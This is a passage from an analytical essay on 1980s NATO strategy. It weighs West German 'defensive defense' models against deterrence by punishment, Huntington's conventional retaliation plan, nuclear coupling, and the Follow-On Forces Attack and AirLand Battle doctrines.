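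NATO's existing army could have assembled 3,000 tanks, but only by taking about two fifths of those it had while dozens of other Warsaw Pact divisions waited across the border. Frandsen considered a similar case, a limited Soviet attack on a united Germany after both alliances had cut their forces. If the attackers halted early, NATO would have an unusually large reserve because it would not have used up its divisions stopping them. But the attackers would also be fresh and well supplied, and Frandsen thought a counteroffensive to restore the border would fail unless they had already exhausted themselves. Negotiating first would not have helped, because it would have given Soviet engineers more time to lay mines.

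NATO could also have seized a strip of East Germany and offered to trade it for the lost ground. Löser's forces could have attempted this within their 40 km limit, but SAS's could not. This is the clearest case in which an ability to attack would have given a government something useful to bargain with. But it would have required the offensive that Bonn had ruled out, with its nuclear risk, to recover 1 percent of the country. Bolin thought a nuclear response to small-scale aggression would be an overreaction, and suggested a conventional attack or a reply on another front or at sea.

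The nearest historical parallel is the start of the 1973 war, although Egypt was attacking to recover land that Israel had occupied since 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, took a shallow strip on the eastern bank and stayed under the cover of their antiaircraft missiles. Frandsen observed that this worked until their tanks advanced beyond that cover. Israel then crossed the canal in a counteroffensive that was about as successful as one can be, and this gave it a strong position in the talks that followed. Under the agreement of January 1974, Israel withdrew from the western bank, and Egypt kept a strip on the eastern one.

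## The objection that it gives up deterrence by punishment

Opponents of defensive defense argued that if NATO could only stop an invasion, Moscow could work out in advance the most it would lose in a failed attack. They wanted Soviet leaders to expect, before starting a war, that they would lose territory they wanted back. Israel could bargain in January 1974 because it had taken such territory from Egypt.

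1. An attacker who faces only deterrence by denial risks the forces he sends and little else, so he can estimate his maximum loss.
2. A threat to his own territory, or to something he values as highly, makes the loss open-ended.
3. A force that cannot attack removes that threat.
4. An attacker who knows his maximum loss is readier to gamble, so deterrence weakens.

According to *Resetting NATO's Defense and Deterrence*, from the Washington research center CSIS, NATO's 1952 strategy combined the two kinds of deterrence, relying on strategic bombing for punishment and on forward defense for denial. But NATO never spelled out what punishment would mean in a conventional war. Bolin listed three wartime goals, which were to defeat the attack, restore the alliance's territory and inflict losses on the attacker out of all proportion to his gains. He wrote that nobody had properly defined the third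 because everyone assumed it meant nuclear retaliation. He also quoted General Rogers, who said that if the Soviet Union attacked, "she is going to suffer, too."

Some invented numbers help to show what the threat adds. Suppose Soviet leaders value the conquest of West Germany at G and think they have a probability p of achieving it. The war costs them L in troops and equipment. They think there is a probability q that NATO will carry out a threat that would cost them a further P, and they value leaving things as they are at S. On average, attacking pays only if

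pG − L − qP > S.

Suppose the gain from a successful attack (G) is 100, the losses from fighting (L) are 30 whether or not the attack succeeds, and the value of not attacking (S) is zero. Without any threat of punishment, an attacker needs a better than 30 percent chance of success to gain by attacking. If NATO threatens damage of 300 and the attacker sees a one-in-ten chance that NATO would carry out the threat, the attacker needs better than 60 percent. If the attacker sees only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the threshold is 33 percent, so the threat adds almost no deterrence.

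Officials in Bonn would have objected to reasoning from averages, because a government may fear a small chance of catastrophe far more than the average loss. Franz-Joseph Schulze, the West German general who had rejected giving up ground to gain time, made this case in Air & Space Forces Association's *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response* (1983). Without a nuclear risk to their own country, he said, the Soviets would find a conventional war "more calculable."

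But Moscow would also have found it hard to calculate the losses from a failed invasion. Bolin thought it would risk only its combat losses, yet the 26 Soviet divisions in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia were both the first wave of any attack and the force that kept the local governments in power. In Levine (1988), *NATO, the Subjective Alliance*, a RAND study of the alliance's debates, the French analyst Pierre Hassner endorses an older judgment that the Soviets could not leave Eastern Europe because their troops provided political control. If a web of infantry had destroyed those divisions, Moscow might have lost control of Eastern Europe even if NATO troops never crossed the border. A small attack that stopped after 30 km would not have run this risk, so the calculable-loss argument is more convincing for limited attacks than for a drive to the Rhine.

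### Huntington's plan for conventional retaliation

In "Conventional Deterrence and Conventional Retaliation in Europe" (*International Security*, winter 1983/84), the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington made the best-known case for punishing the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons. He thought the nuclear threat was losing credibility and that denial alone let Moscow limit its risk. He wanted NATO to plan an offensive into Eastern Europe that would start as soon as the Soviets attacked, rather than after the defense had stopped them.

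Huntington's target was Eastern Europe, which gave the Soviet Union a deep buffer but whose governments depended on Soviet support. Michael Petersen of the US Naval War College explains in *The Perils of Conventional Deterrence by Punishment* (2016) that Huntington wanted to turn this depth into a liability by splitting the satellites from Moscow. NATO could have threatened something Soviet leaders valued highly without attacking Soviet territory.

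Huntington also expected the threat to weaken the attack. As long as NATO ruled out crossing the border, Soviet commanders could strip the defenses of Eastern Europe and mass everything for a breakthrough. If they had to guard East Germany and Czechoslovakia, they would need to keep some divisions behind.

Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, argued in his annual report for the 1983 fiscal year that the risk of a counteroffensive against the enemy's vulnerable points strengthened deterrence. *A Possible Fallback Counteroffensive Option in a European War* (Remnek 1985), a US Air Force paper that quotes Weinberger, considered what NATO could do if the central front collapsed. It could attack north from southern France to recover West Germany, or east from northern Italy through Yugoslavia and then north toward the Baltic. Remnek preferred the French route but thought it might depend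 on the Italian one, because the Soviets would hold troops back only if they believed that Eastern Europe was in danger.

It is harder to say which divisions would have stayed behind to defend the border. Of the 57 in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 31 were East European. By the usual estimate of one division for every 25 to 30 km, holding a 750 km front required 25 to 30 divisions. On paper, the East European divisions could have guarded the whole border and freed every Soviet division to attack.

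Huntington's argument therefore depends on the Soviets distrusting their allies, and there were grounds for distrust. The Offense-Defense Working Group's *The Future of Containment* (1988), a study for a US government commission on which Huntington sat, called the wartime performance of the East Europeans uncertain. Remnek was more cautious about how much NATO could benefit. He expected East Europeans to give major help only after an offensive had begun to succeed, and not even then if they suspected that Washington would trade them back to Moscow for West German territory.

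Dunn's *Military Strategy In Transition* (1984) collected responses to Huntington. One objection in the debate was that the Soviet Union had at least 65 divisions in its European military districts, a wider area than the one in which the Office of Technology Assessment had counted 38. Moscow could have sent these divisions against a NATO offensive without drawing on its first wave. The diversion would still have helped NATO, since fewer follow-on forces would have reached West Germany, but it would have done little to stop the initial breakthrough. The same critics thought Washington would have to consider bringing back the draft, which it had ended in 1973.

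NATO was also short of divisions. Schulze, who was no dove, said it lacked the forces for major counterattacks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 3* (1986) projected that 22 NATO divisions would face 25 Soviet and East German divisions in a short-notice attack. Those numbers were close enough for a defense, but any corps sent to attack Leipzig would have been unavailable to defend West Germany when it was most needed.

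The plan also had a political difficulty. A threat can stop an enemy only if he can escape the damage by stopping, so NATO would have had to offer to return whatever part of Eastern Europe it had taken. Remnek thought the United States could not do this, because it would be bargaining over millions of people with kinship ties to the West. But if NATO meant to keep what it took, Soviet leaders would have had no reason to give up. They would have been fighting for the survival of their empire, and Remnek admitted that losing their buffer would make them more likely to use nuclear weapons. He would have chosen an East European offensive only if the alternatives were surrender or nuclear escalation.

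Huntington's threat would certainly have made the attacker's possible loss more open-ended than any infantry web could. But it would have done so by threatening something that Moscow might have used nuclear weapons to keep, so a strategy meant to reduce NATO's dependence on nuclear escalation could easily have caused that escalation.

### The American guarantee

The West German government had ruled out offensives into Eastern Europe, so it could not adopt Huntington's plan. Officials in Bonn who worried about losing deterrence by punishment were thinking mainly of American nuclear weapons. They wanted "coupling," a link between West Germany's defense and the American nuclear arsenal so close that neither superpower could expect a war in Europe to spare its own territory.

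Schulze described an "indivisible linkage" between conventional forces, nuclear weapons in Europe and the long-range weapons in the United States. If NATO gave up the option of using nuclear weapons first, he argued, Soviet and American territory would be safe in a conventional war, and Germans would bear nearly all the destruction. He thought the alliance rested on equal risks, and that the superpowers might fight a war they could survive. He and other officials had the same worry about defensive defense, because nearly all the proposals removed the nuclear steps between a conventional battle and a strike on the Soviet Union.

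According to Levine, every European government in NATO held some version of this view in the late 1980s. He called them the "Couplers." Most of them accepted that stronger conventional forces were useful, partly because an American president who had to choose at once between defeat and nuclear war might give up Europe. Others feared that raising the nuclear threshold too far would suggest that Washington no longer meant to cross it. The American analyst Leon Sloss, whom Levine quotes, thought Americans saw the US Army in Germany as a "firebreak" that would keep a war from spreading, while Europeans saw it as a "fuse."

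The missiles that NATO decided to deploy in 1979 served deterrence by punishment. Kelleher (1989), in *Offensive Versus Defensive Tradeoffs in the European Theater*, called the decision basically political. Planners chose appropriate military targets only after a considerable time. The missiles mattered because Europeans could see them and the Soviet Union would have no sanctuary from them.

Kelleher, an American political scientist, also noticed that European strategists disliked any defensive system that could work independently of the rest of the military balance. She was writing about missile defense, which they feared would let the United States protect itself and neglect Europe. A similar fear applied to an infantry web that could hold the Soviet army without American help. But she added that one could reverse the logic, and the same is true for ground forces. With time to think and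 an army in Germany that was not about to collapse, a president might have found the American guarantee easier to keep.

### Would Moscow have believed it?

Many Americans doubted that the United States would ever take the last step. William Kaufmann, who had advised the Pentagon in the 1960s, wrote in 1983 that the probability of an American first strike on the Soviet Union in answer to a conventional invasion had been close to zero for at least 25 years. If he was right, defensive defense would have given up a threat that NATO was already very unlikely to carry out.

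Officials could reply that even a very doubtful threat deters if it is terrible enough. In the formula above, let P be 10,000 to represent the destruction of the Soviet Union. A 1 percent chance of it then gives an attacker an average expected loss of 100, as much as he could gain from certain victory, so he can never expect to gain by attacking. Levine cites McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who attributed peace in Europe to "the whole range of consequences that aggression would entail." On this view, whether Soviet leaders could be sure a president would not give the order matters more than whether he really would.

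That reply applies to a defensive strategy as well as to NATO's existing one, provided the United States keeps its nuclear weapons. A Soviet general facing an infantry web could not have been sure how Washington would react if he broke through, whatever NATO had declared. Schulze himself warned that a conventional war between the superpowers would probably escalate, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would be calculable. His worry makes sense only if Soviet leaders had underestimated the danger.

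Jonathan Dean, whose survey of alternative defense plans appeared in 1987, doubted that the location of American missiles made much difference. Levine quotes Dean's view that a president would decide according to the overall situation, and could use many other weapons if there were no missiles on the ground in Europe. Karsten Voigt, the Social Democrat who compared the West German models, thought in 1984 that nuclear artillery and nuclear mines added little to deterrence, since both sides could imagine using them in Central Europe without any greater risk of escalation. He supported a nuclear-free zone reaching about 150 km on each side of the border, but wanted to keep longer-range missiles until Moscow reduced its own.

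### Threats that invite a first strike

Threatening punishment can also make an attack more likely. A 2025 publication by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors restraint abroad, compares a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does to someone who grabs for the gun because they expect to be shot anyway. *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (2018), an article in a US Air Force journal, argues that a threat meant to make war less attractive can also make peace less attractive.

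In the formula, that value is S. Suppose NATO builds an army that can march into Eastern Europe, adding 30 to the expected cost of attacking, as in the earlier example. If Soviet leaders also fear that NATO might use this army first, and S falls from zero to −30, they need only a 30 percent chance of success, as they did before NATO made the threat. The result depends on how frightened they are, and Mahncke saw little sign in 1986 that NATO's existing forces frightened them.

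An army built for Huntington's strategy might have provoked Moscow. Weinberger insisted that planning for a counteroffensive "is not provocative." But Remnek thought that winning East European support for one would require secret organizing well before it began. The Soviet secret police would presumably have found some of it, giving Moscow evidence that Western agents were preparing for the loss of its empire. Andreas von Bülow, who wanted armor behind his infantry belt, said that tensions would relax only when the East did not feel threatened.

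The greater danger came from weapons that were both threatening and exposed. *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe*, a Los Angeles Times article, argued that two equal forces could not be secure if each was strong in attack and vulnerable to surprise, because each could hope to win by moving first. Halving both forces would not have helped. The Heritage Foundation, which favored a tougher NATO, saw the same problem in the alliance's nuclear forces. It warned that, without defenses against Soviet missiles, NATO might have to launch its nuclear weapons very early to avoid losing them.

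An enemy could destroy missiles on trucks and bombers on known airfields in a surprise attack, which gives their owner a reason to fire first. Submarines are harder to destroy by surprise, so their owner has little reason to do so. That is one reason the designers of defensive defense preferred a small nuclear force at sea.

### Whether denial deters better

Supporters of defensive defense denied that it offered less deterrence. They thought a reliable defense would deter better than a doubtful threat, because soldiers already in position would fight when an invader arrived, whereas a government might decide not to retaliate.

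Petersen makes the modern case for denial over punishment. He argues that an attacker may value his prize more than anything the defender can destroy, and that nobody knows beforehand how much damage will be enough to deter him. He suggests that if the US Navy sank China's entire East Sea Fleet but China still held Taiwan, Chinese leaders might count it as a victory. Denial threatens the attacker's chance of getting the prize, and Petersen thinks it also carries less risk of escalation because it needs fewer attacks on the enemy's homeland. But he was writing about Russia and China in 2016, and he accepted that punishment had been more practical in the 1980s, when NATO could have threatened Moscow's allies without attacking Russia.

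This argument depends above all on the defense being reliable. A Soviet planner who gave himself a 20 percent chance of breaking the SAS web would have had good reason not to attack. But if NATO had renounced every other means of deterrence, a planner who had found a way through the web would have had almost no other reason to hesitate. Nobody had tested the web outside small simulations, and the existing defense inspired little confidence either. The Heritage Foundation cites a May 1985 report in which NATO's Military Committee warned that, on current trends, the alliance's conventional forces could not hold long enough for the allies to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government that was unsure of its defense had good reason to keep some threat of punishment in case that defense failed.

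### The small nuclear force in the defensive models

Most of the West German designers kept some ability to punish an attacker by including a small nuclear force at sea, which Voigt found in all six of the models he compared. Such a minimum deterrent only has to survive a first strike and still be able to do terrible damage, so it does not have to match the enemy's arsenal.

A successful defense would have made a retaliatory force more necessary. The Offense-Defense Working Group thought Soviet leaders might turn to nuclear weapons if stronger Western forces left them unsure of winning, or if their invasion stalled. SAS intended to stall it within 45 km of the border. Spreading infantry over the countryside would have given the Soviets fewer targets on the battlefield, but it could not have protected a city such as Hanover. If there were no threat of retaliation, Moscow could have demanded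 that the defenders stop fighting or lose a city, and Bonn would have had no means of deterring the strike.

The models that kept a small nuclear force still needed a country to provide it. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so the submarines would have had to be American, British or French. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, Britain and France regarded their weapons as the last line of their own defense, and Levine found that Paris was unwilling to give West Germany absolute guarantees. The models therefore still had the problem of coupling, because they depended on an American president who would risk American cities for German ones.

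They did make the promise easier to believe by limiting it to retaliation for a nuclear strike. In 1982 Bundy and three other former American officials, including Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in the 1960s, took the same position when they asked whether NATO should renounce the first use of nuclear weapons. They would have kept the commitment to answer any nuclear attack on West Germany with American nuclear weapons, and they denied that renouncing first use meant abandoning an ally.

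Other supporters of defensive defense wanted no nuclear weapons at all. Levine placed them in the European peace movement, whose more radical members included the West German Greens and some church groups. Many of them also wanted to leave or dissolve NATO. The more moderate British Labour Party proposed in the 1987 election to scrap Britain's nuclear weapons, send the American ones home and spend the savings on conventional forces. But it wanted to stay in NATO, which would have kept Britain allied to a nuclear power. The West German Social Democrats promised to remove the new American missiles from West Germany without giving up nuclear deterrence in Europe.

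| Position | What Moscow would risk by a conventional attack | What it would risk by a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's flexible response | Its army, then nuclear escalation | Nuclear retaliation |
| Huntington | Its army and Eastern Europe, then nuclear escalation | Nuclear retaliation |
| Löser, von Bülow, von Müller | Its army and perhaps a strip of Eastern Europe | Retaliation from a small force at sea |
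| Afheldt | Its army, and possibly a last nuclear signal | Retaliation from a small force at sea |
| SAS | Its army | Retaliation from a small force at sea |
| Greens and church groups that rejected nuclear weapons and NATO | Its army | Nothing beyond its army |

The table shows declared policy, but Moscow could not have ruled out American escalation under any plan that kept West Germany in NATO. The objection is therefore only partly right about SAS and the other West German models. It applies much more strongly to a West Germany that had left the alliance and had no nuclear protection. Soviet leaders could have attacked it with conventional forces and, if its infantry had held, threatened a nuclear strike without fearing one in return.

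## The conflict with Follow-On Forces Attack and AirLand Battle

NATO's commanders also wanted to depend less on nuclear weapons, but they proposed to do it by striking deeper into Warsaw Pact territory. Two such plans appeared at almost the same time. Follow-On Forces Attack (FOFA), a NATO concept, called for hitting Soviet reinforcements far behind the front with aircraft and missiles. AirLand Battle, a US Army doctrine, combined such strikes with early counterattacks on the ground. Together the plans required long-range weapons and large armored reserves, and several versions of defensive defense gave up one or both. Officials could therefore object that adopting defensive defense would mean abandoning plans NATO had just made.

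### Why General Rogers wanted to strike deep

Diver (1990), in *NATO's Follow-On Forces Attack (FOFA) Concept*, traced the plan to a study, "To Attack and Destroy the Second Echelon," that General Rogers ordered from his staff in 1979, when he became NATO's supreme commander in Europe. In 1981 his headquarters learned that the Warsaw Pact was testing operational maneuver groups, which could go into action ahead of the second echelon. The planners then widened the target to every enemy unit behind the troops already fighting.

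Rogers thought NATO's forward corps could hold the first Soviet divisions but would wear out as fresh ones arrived. The corps could not gain time by retreating because, as he put it, allied soil was "neither expendable nor negotiable." Van Alstyne (1986) explained in *Should the U.S. Army's AirLand Battle Doctrine Be Acceptable to NATO?* that Rogers meant to gain depth on the enemy's side of the front instead.

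Rogers could benefit from delaying Soviet reinforcements without having to destroy them. A long enough delay would have let the defenders fight one wave at a time and let him put off asking for nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical example, three NATO divisions face four Soviet ones, and four more Soviet divisions are due two days later. If both sides lose half their strength in those two days, the Soviet advantage grows from 1.3:1 to 4:1 when the reinforcements arrive. If air and missile strikes keep half of the new divisions away, it grows only to 2.7:1.

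A strike would have begun with radar aircraft on NATO's side of the border watching the roads and railways to the east. Computers would have combined their reports with other intelligence, and a commander would have chosen the targets. Missiles would mostly have attacked fixed targets such as bridges, rail junctions and airfields, and aircraft would mostly have attacked moving ones. The Air & Space Forces Association's *NATO On the Upbeat* (1984) describes a scenario in which NATO first destroys the bridges and tunnels ahead of the Soviet columns, then scatters small antitank munitions over the vehicles that pile up behind them. An air officer said that bombers had always attacked such targets, but with information two days old. He wanted to find a derailed train while it was still blocking the line, attack it, and hit the traffic behind it two hours later.

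Geography made it easier to attack Soviet reinforcements on their way to the front. They had to cross several large rivers, including the Vistula and the Oder, and NATO expected most of them to depend on the East German railways. But NATO would have had little time. The Austrian military historian Heinz Magenheimer reported in 1984 that second-echelon armies were due on the battlefield about two days after the attack began. He wrote that NATO needed weapons that could reach at least 300 km beyond the front, and preferably 800 km, to disrupt their journey.

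On November 9, 1984, NATO's Defence Planning Committee, made up of the countries in the alliance's military structure, approved FOFA as a long-term planning guideline, which did not require any country to buy anything. A few weeks earlier, a senior allied source had told NZPA-Reuter, "It costs them nothing to approve this." The agency's article, *Proposed N.A.T.O. tactic seen as defective*, added that the ministers were not being asked to adopt AirLand Battle, which would have meant controversial counterattacks.

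### How AirLand Battle differed

The US Army published its AirLand Battle doctrine in August 1982 in its main field manual, FM 100-5. The 1976 edition had told commanders to find the enemy's main thrust and mass their firepower in front of it. Many American officers thought this left the initiative to the Soviets and would exhaust the defenders as one wave after another attacked. The new manual told commanders to attack even while defending, from an unexpected direction if possible, and to fight the enemy's front and rear units at the same time.

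A brigade had to prepare for enemy forces up to 15 km away, which could arrive in about 12 hours, a division for those up to 70 km away, and a corps for those up to 150 km away, about three days' march. The corps would use aircraft and rockets to delay the more distant units and open a gap between the first and second echelons. While the gap lasted, American brigades or divisions would drive into the flank and rear of the leading Soviet divisions. The attack would also destroy fuel and ammunition, which the first-echelon divisions would in any case have used up within two or three days.

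Magenheimer cites an American estimate that an armored division attacking 50 to 70 km into the enemy's rear at 10 km an hour would need about 20 hours, including six on the objective, and 2,000 tons of artillery ammunition. Some American officers concluded that nothing larger than a brigade should try such an attack.

FOFA and AirLand Battle used deep strikes for different purposes. Rogers wanted central control of the aircraft and missiles so that he could thin out enemy reinforcements along the whole front. An American corps commander wanted to hold off the particular divisions that could spoil his counterattack, and to plan for that he had to know early how many aircraft he would get. Van Alstyne, a US Army lieutenant colonel, expected the two demands to compete for the same sorties.

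It was less clear how far the ground troops might go. *European Views on FOFA*, a chapter of a 1987 assessment for the US Congress, attributes to AirLand Battle counterattacks by ground forces up to 150 km beyond the front. K.-Peter Stratmann, a West German defense analyst, read the manual more narrowly. In a 1984 essay that accompanied Magenheimer's, he argued that heavy units would go no more than 30 to 70 km beyond the defender's front line and that only small special or airborne units would go farther. Since that line lay inside West Germany, the tanks would barely have entered East Germany. His reading fits the text of the manual he quotes, but a corps commander whose counterattack was succeeding might have wanted to go farther. Magenheimer thought it would be hard to ask any commander to stop at the border.

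Rogers said publicly in October 1983 that NATO would not use the AirLand Battle concept in Western Europe. The 1986 edition of the US Army's AirLand Battle manual stated explicitly that NATO's plans took priority, and the general in charge of Army doctrine pointed to the manual's treatment of the ban on crossing international borders.

| | FOFA | AirLand Battle | SAS web, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
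| Main aim | Keep reinforcements away from the front | Isolate and defeat the first echelon with counterattacks | Slow the invader and destroy him inside the web |
| Reach of fire | Eventually hundreds of kilometers beyond the front | Up to 150 km for a corps | Mostly West German ground |
| Ground attacks across the border | None | Possible, if higher command allowed them | None planned |
| Control of attack aircraft | Central, for the whole front | Early allocation to corps commanders | No aircraft for deep attack |
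| Tanks and other armor | NATO's existing forces | Large reserves able to attack independently | About 2,350 tanks dependent on the web |

### What Bonn accepted and what it refused

The West German government supported FOFA but gave it lower priority than stopping the first echelon and winning the air battle. Defense Minister Manfred Wörner said in February 1984 that fighting the second echelon would make little sense once the first had reached the Rhine. The government was more guarded about AirLand Battle. The defense ministry wrote in its 1985 White Paper that the American doctrine applied in Europe only as far as it agreed with the principles of NATO defense. It also described future strikes on follow-on forces as having "nothing to do with offensive operations."

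This care had a domestic reason. According to *European Views on FOFA*, no West German government could declare a policy of advancing far beyond the border or withdrawing far from it. An uproar followed when the public learned that the head of the West German army had signed a paper called *AirLand Battle 2000*. The paper was a long-range study of warfare after 1995. Stratmann complained that critics had confused it with the field manual and wrongly thought Bonn had accepted American doctrine for NATO.

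Bonn did not want NATO to confine its fire to West Germany, however. According to Stratmann, one of the demands West German governments had made since the 1950s was that NATO be willing to strike the enemy's hinterland. If the fighting stayed on NATO's side, he argued, the victim of an attack would bear all its risks and losses. The government therefore accepted aircraft and missile strikes across the border but not large ground offensives. Stratmann wrote that NATO had no plans to send ground troops across the border, though he thought a small counterattack might be allowed in a particular case.

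The opposition parties rejected both concepts. The Greens' long 1984 study *Angriff als Verteidigung* ("Attack as Defense") linked FOFA and AirLand Battle to American plans for widening a war. The opposition formally condemned FOFA and proposed alternatives, including small, lightly armored antitank units that would leave NATO physically unable to attack. British Labour and other socialist parties in Europe largely shared these ideas. Many political supporters of defensive defense therefore saw it as an alternative to FOFA and would have welcomed the objection that the two were incompatible.

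The dispute cooled quickly. By 1987 the opposition parties had found FOFA too technical to interest voters, and they risked losing moderate supporters by attacking a plan to rely less on nuclear weapons. They kept their formal objections but pressed them less often.

### Deep strike and the partial exceptions

The conflict was sharpest over aircraft and missiles. The SAS model had no aircraft for attacks deep in Eastern Europe, and Afheldt's teams could not have reached a bridge over the Oder. But FOFA required many long-range weapons. Magenheimer reported estimates of 900 conventional missiles to attack the 30 to 40 most important airfields and another 5,000 to attack the reinforcements. Any model that ruled out strikes deep in Eastern Europe would have excluded those weapons.

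Albrecht von Müller's "integrated defense" was a partial exception, because its fire zone reached up to 50 km into East Germany. According to Magenheimer, only 4 percent of the valuable fixed targets lay within 30 km of the border, but 48 percent of the moving ones did. Von Müller's drones and mines could thus have attacked a large share of the tank columns but almost none of the airfields and railway junctions. They could also have reached some second-echelon regiments. According to *New Technology for NATO*, the study that *European Views on FOFA* belongs to, planners expected these regiments to assemble 30 to 70 km behind the front and second-echelon divisions 70 to 150 km behind it.

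Löser's plan was a different kind of exception because it allowed ground forces to raid up to 40 km into Warsaw Pact territory. This put it closer to AirLand Battle than the official West German position was.

The gap was also narrower from NATO's side, because the West Europeans wanted a much shallower FOFA than Rogers did. The Dutch meant to concentrate on ranges of about 30 km, where they thought they could best identify regiments on their way to the battle. The West German army wanted better artillery, rocket launchers and reconnaissance drones. It believed that destroying targets farther away cost more, so it could afford only a limited deep-strike force. By 1987 some European governments had become willing to discuss ranges of up to 150 km, but they were mostly buying equipment for the close battle. Dutch defense ministry officials said in early 1986 that NATO's endorsement had not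 yet affected what they planned to buy.

SAS also wanted artillery, rockets, drones and sensors, so much of what NATO's European members bought under the name of FOFA would have suited the web. But both SAS and von Müller relied on antitank attack drones, which the West German ministry did not budget for until 1997.

### Reserves, command and money

AirLand Battle required large reserves that could attack on their own. The US Army was increasing its tank battalions from 54 tanks to 58 and its armored divisions from 18,300 men to almost 20,000. SAS instead wanted mobile battalions that relied on the web, and it expected the allies to provide more than half of them. An American battalion trained and equipped to depend on West German depots would have been of little use in Korea or the Persian Gulf. FM 100-5 applied worldwide, so the Army had good reason to refuse to reorganize its European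 corps this way. West Germany could have built a web without American agreement, but the web would have had to work alongside American corps that still planned to maneuver.

This would have been awkward, though perhaps not impossible. NATO already let each army fight in its own way as long as it could work with its neighbors, and Van Alstyne described how much the methods varied. The British planned strong forward positions backed by scattered antitank teams of squad or platoon size, which would let the tanks pass and then fire at them from the flank and rear before a larger counterattack. The Belgians planned overlapping positions held by platoons and companies. These tactics had a lot in common with the SAS web, although the web was much thinner and deeper.

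Critics could also object that FOFA and SAS's web needed different styles of command. FOFA called for one headquarters to direct aircraft and missiles across the whole front, whereas SAS wanted its teams to keep fighting if they lost contact with higher command. But an air commander at NATO headquarters could have sent bombers against a railway bridge without giving orders to an infantry team near Hanover. FOFA conflicted more directly with AirLand Battle, because corps commanders and NATO's high command both wanted to direct the same aircraft. Van Alstyne thought commanders could settle this by setting priorities, and concluded that the two doctrines were compatible. If so, a different style of command does not seem a strong reason to reject the web.

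Money was a more serious problem. Rogers and other supporters first claimed that FOFA would need defense spending to grow by 4 percent a year, only one point more than the 3 percent that the allies had promised and mostly failed to deliver. NATO's Defence Research Group, an advisory body, later put the cost at $40 billion to $50 billion over ten years. To pay their usual share, the main European allies would have had to raise spending two to three times as fast as they had in recent years. A government that also wanted to equip 450 web battalions would have had to choose between them and FOFA. But the allies had already chosen not to spend much more, so in the 1980s the web would have competed mainly with new tanks and Tornado attack aircraft.

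### Whether deep strikes would have worked

The conflict mattered only if NATO would have lost something valuable by giving up FOFA. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Technology for NATO* (1987) judged that NATO's existing ability to carry it out was "quite limited." NATO did not have enough reconnaissance to find the targets, enough effective munitions and weapons to deliver them, or a complete system that could act quickly over a large area. Most of the missing equipment was in the later stages of development. The Office was fairly confident that each item could work, but less sure how the items would perform together against an enemy trying to disrupt them.

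Their concern is easy to quantify. Diver reproduced the office's list of eight things that had to go right.

1. Sensors find and identify the target.
2. Staff analyze the information in time.
3. A commander assigns weapons to the target.
4. An aircraft or missile carries the weapon toward it.
5. Controllers guide it to where the target will be by then.
6. The weapon engages the target.
7. The munition destroys it.
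8. Aircraft, bases, launchers and sensors survive to repeat the attack.

If each of the eight steps works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). The figure is 66 percent if each step works 95 percent of the time, and 17 percent if each works 80 percent of the time. A commander could allow for some failures by sending more missiles, and could try again if the target was a bridge. But a tank column keeps moving, so the crews attacking it needed a position report only minutes old.

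The Soviet army planned to make its columns harder to find. Magenheimer reported that a waiting division would spread over an area of 20 by 30 km. A tank division's 328 tanks would then average about one for every two square kilometers, though in practice they would stand in groups. The terrain would also hide some of them from a radar aircraft that stayed on NATO's side of the front. From a height of 10 km, and 150 km from the target, its beam would meet the ground at only about 3 degrees. A wood 20 m high would hide the 350 m behind it, and a hill 100 m high would hide 1.7 km. Most roads would still have been visible on the north German plain, but not in the hills farther south.

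The aircraft were also at risk. NATO had about 1,600 combat aircraft in Western Europe, Magenheimer wrote, but only about a third suited attacks far behind the front, and commanders would need many of those to hit Soviet airfields in the first hours. An officer at Rogers's headquarters told the Air & Space Forces Association that without effective ways to suppress Soviet air defenses, "we are going to get shot down." If each suitable aircraft flew two missions a day, losing 2 percent on every mission would destroy 18 percent of them in five days. At 5 percent the loss would be 40 percent, and at 10 percent it would be 65 percent. NATO would have had to rely increasingly on missiles to make these attacks, and in 1987 it had few that could.

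Steven Canby, who had argued for larger reserves in the 1970s, was one of FOFA's best-known critics. He concluded in a 1984 report that its systems were very vulnerable to jamming and deception and that their backers had greatly underestimated the cost. David Greenwood, a British defense academic, thought that Soviet doctrine now emphasized rapid breakthroughs by maneuver groups just behind the front, so the waves that FOFA was designed to stop might matter less.

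Defenders of the plan replied that maneuver groups were follow-on forces too, until they entered the battle. Diver added that the Soviets would still have had to arrange their divisions in echelons where the terrain and the size of the attack required it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, FOFA could be "enormously effective" if the Soviets depended heavily on follow-on forces and NATO could find them. It would be worth less if the Soviets put more divisions in the first wave, but they would then have to bring those divisions forward before the war, and NATO might notice.

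The Gulf War of 1991 gave some support to FOFA's technology. Two prototype Joint STARS aircraft, built to track ground vehicles by radar, detected Iraqi columns, and the US Army used its new long-range tactical missile for the first time. But coalition aircraft soon controlled the sky and had more than five weeks to attack before the ground offensive. European officers had worried that the Americans tested such systems under ideal conditions in the desert, and the war was also fought in a desert. The war therefore showed that the systems could work, but not that NATO could have stopped Soviet reinforcements in Central Europe within two days.

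The argument that defensive defense would have deprived NATO of an effective FOFA is therefore weak for the mid-1980s, when NATO had little of the equipment FOFA required, and stronger for the 1990s. Officials who rejected the web in 1985 because of FOFA were choosing between two untested plans.

### Early mobilization and first strikes

Supporters of defensive defense argued that NATO would be safer without either plan. AirLand Battle relied on heavy units, and Conetta and Knight warned that moving them toward the border in a crisis could alarm Moscow. But if governments delayed the move, their troops might have to fight unprepared. NATO's concentrated formations, whether near the border or in reserve, would also be good targets for a Soviet strike at the start of a war. Conetta and Knight wrote in 1990 that the problem would grow as Soviet troops went home, because a NATO army trained for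 deep attack would then look more dangerous to Moscow.

*European Views on FOFA* describes a related charge that European critics made against FOFA. A commander who expected to lose his missiles in the first hours might want to launch them before then. Soviet officers who saw a missile coming could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead, and they might answer with nuclear weapons before it landed. Wörner was worried enough about this confusion to reject an American idea to base Minuteman missiles in Europe with conventional warheads instead of their usual nuclear ones.

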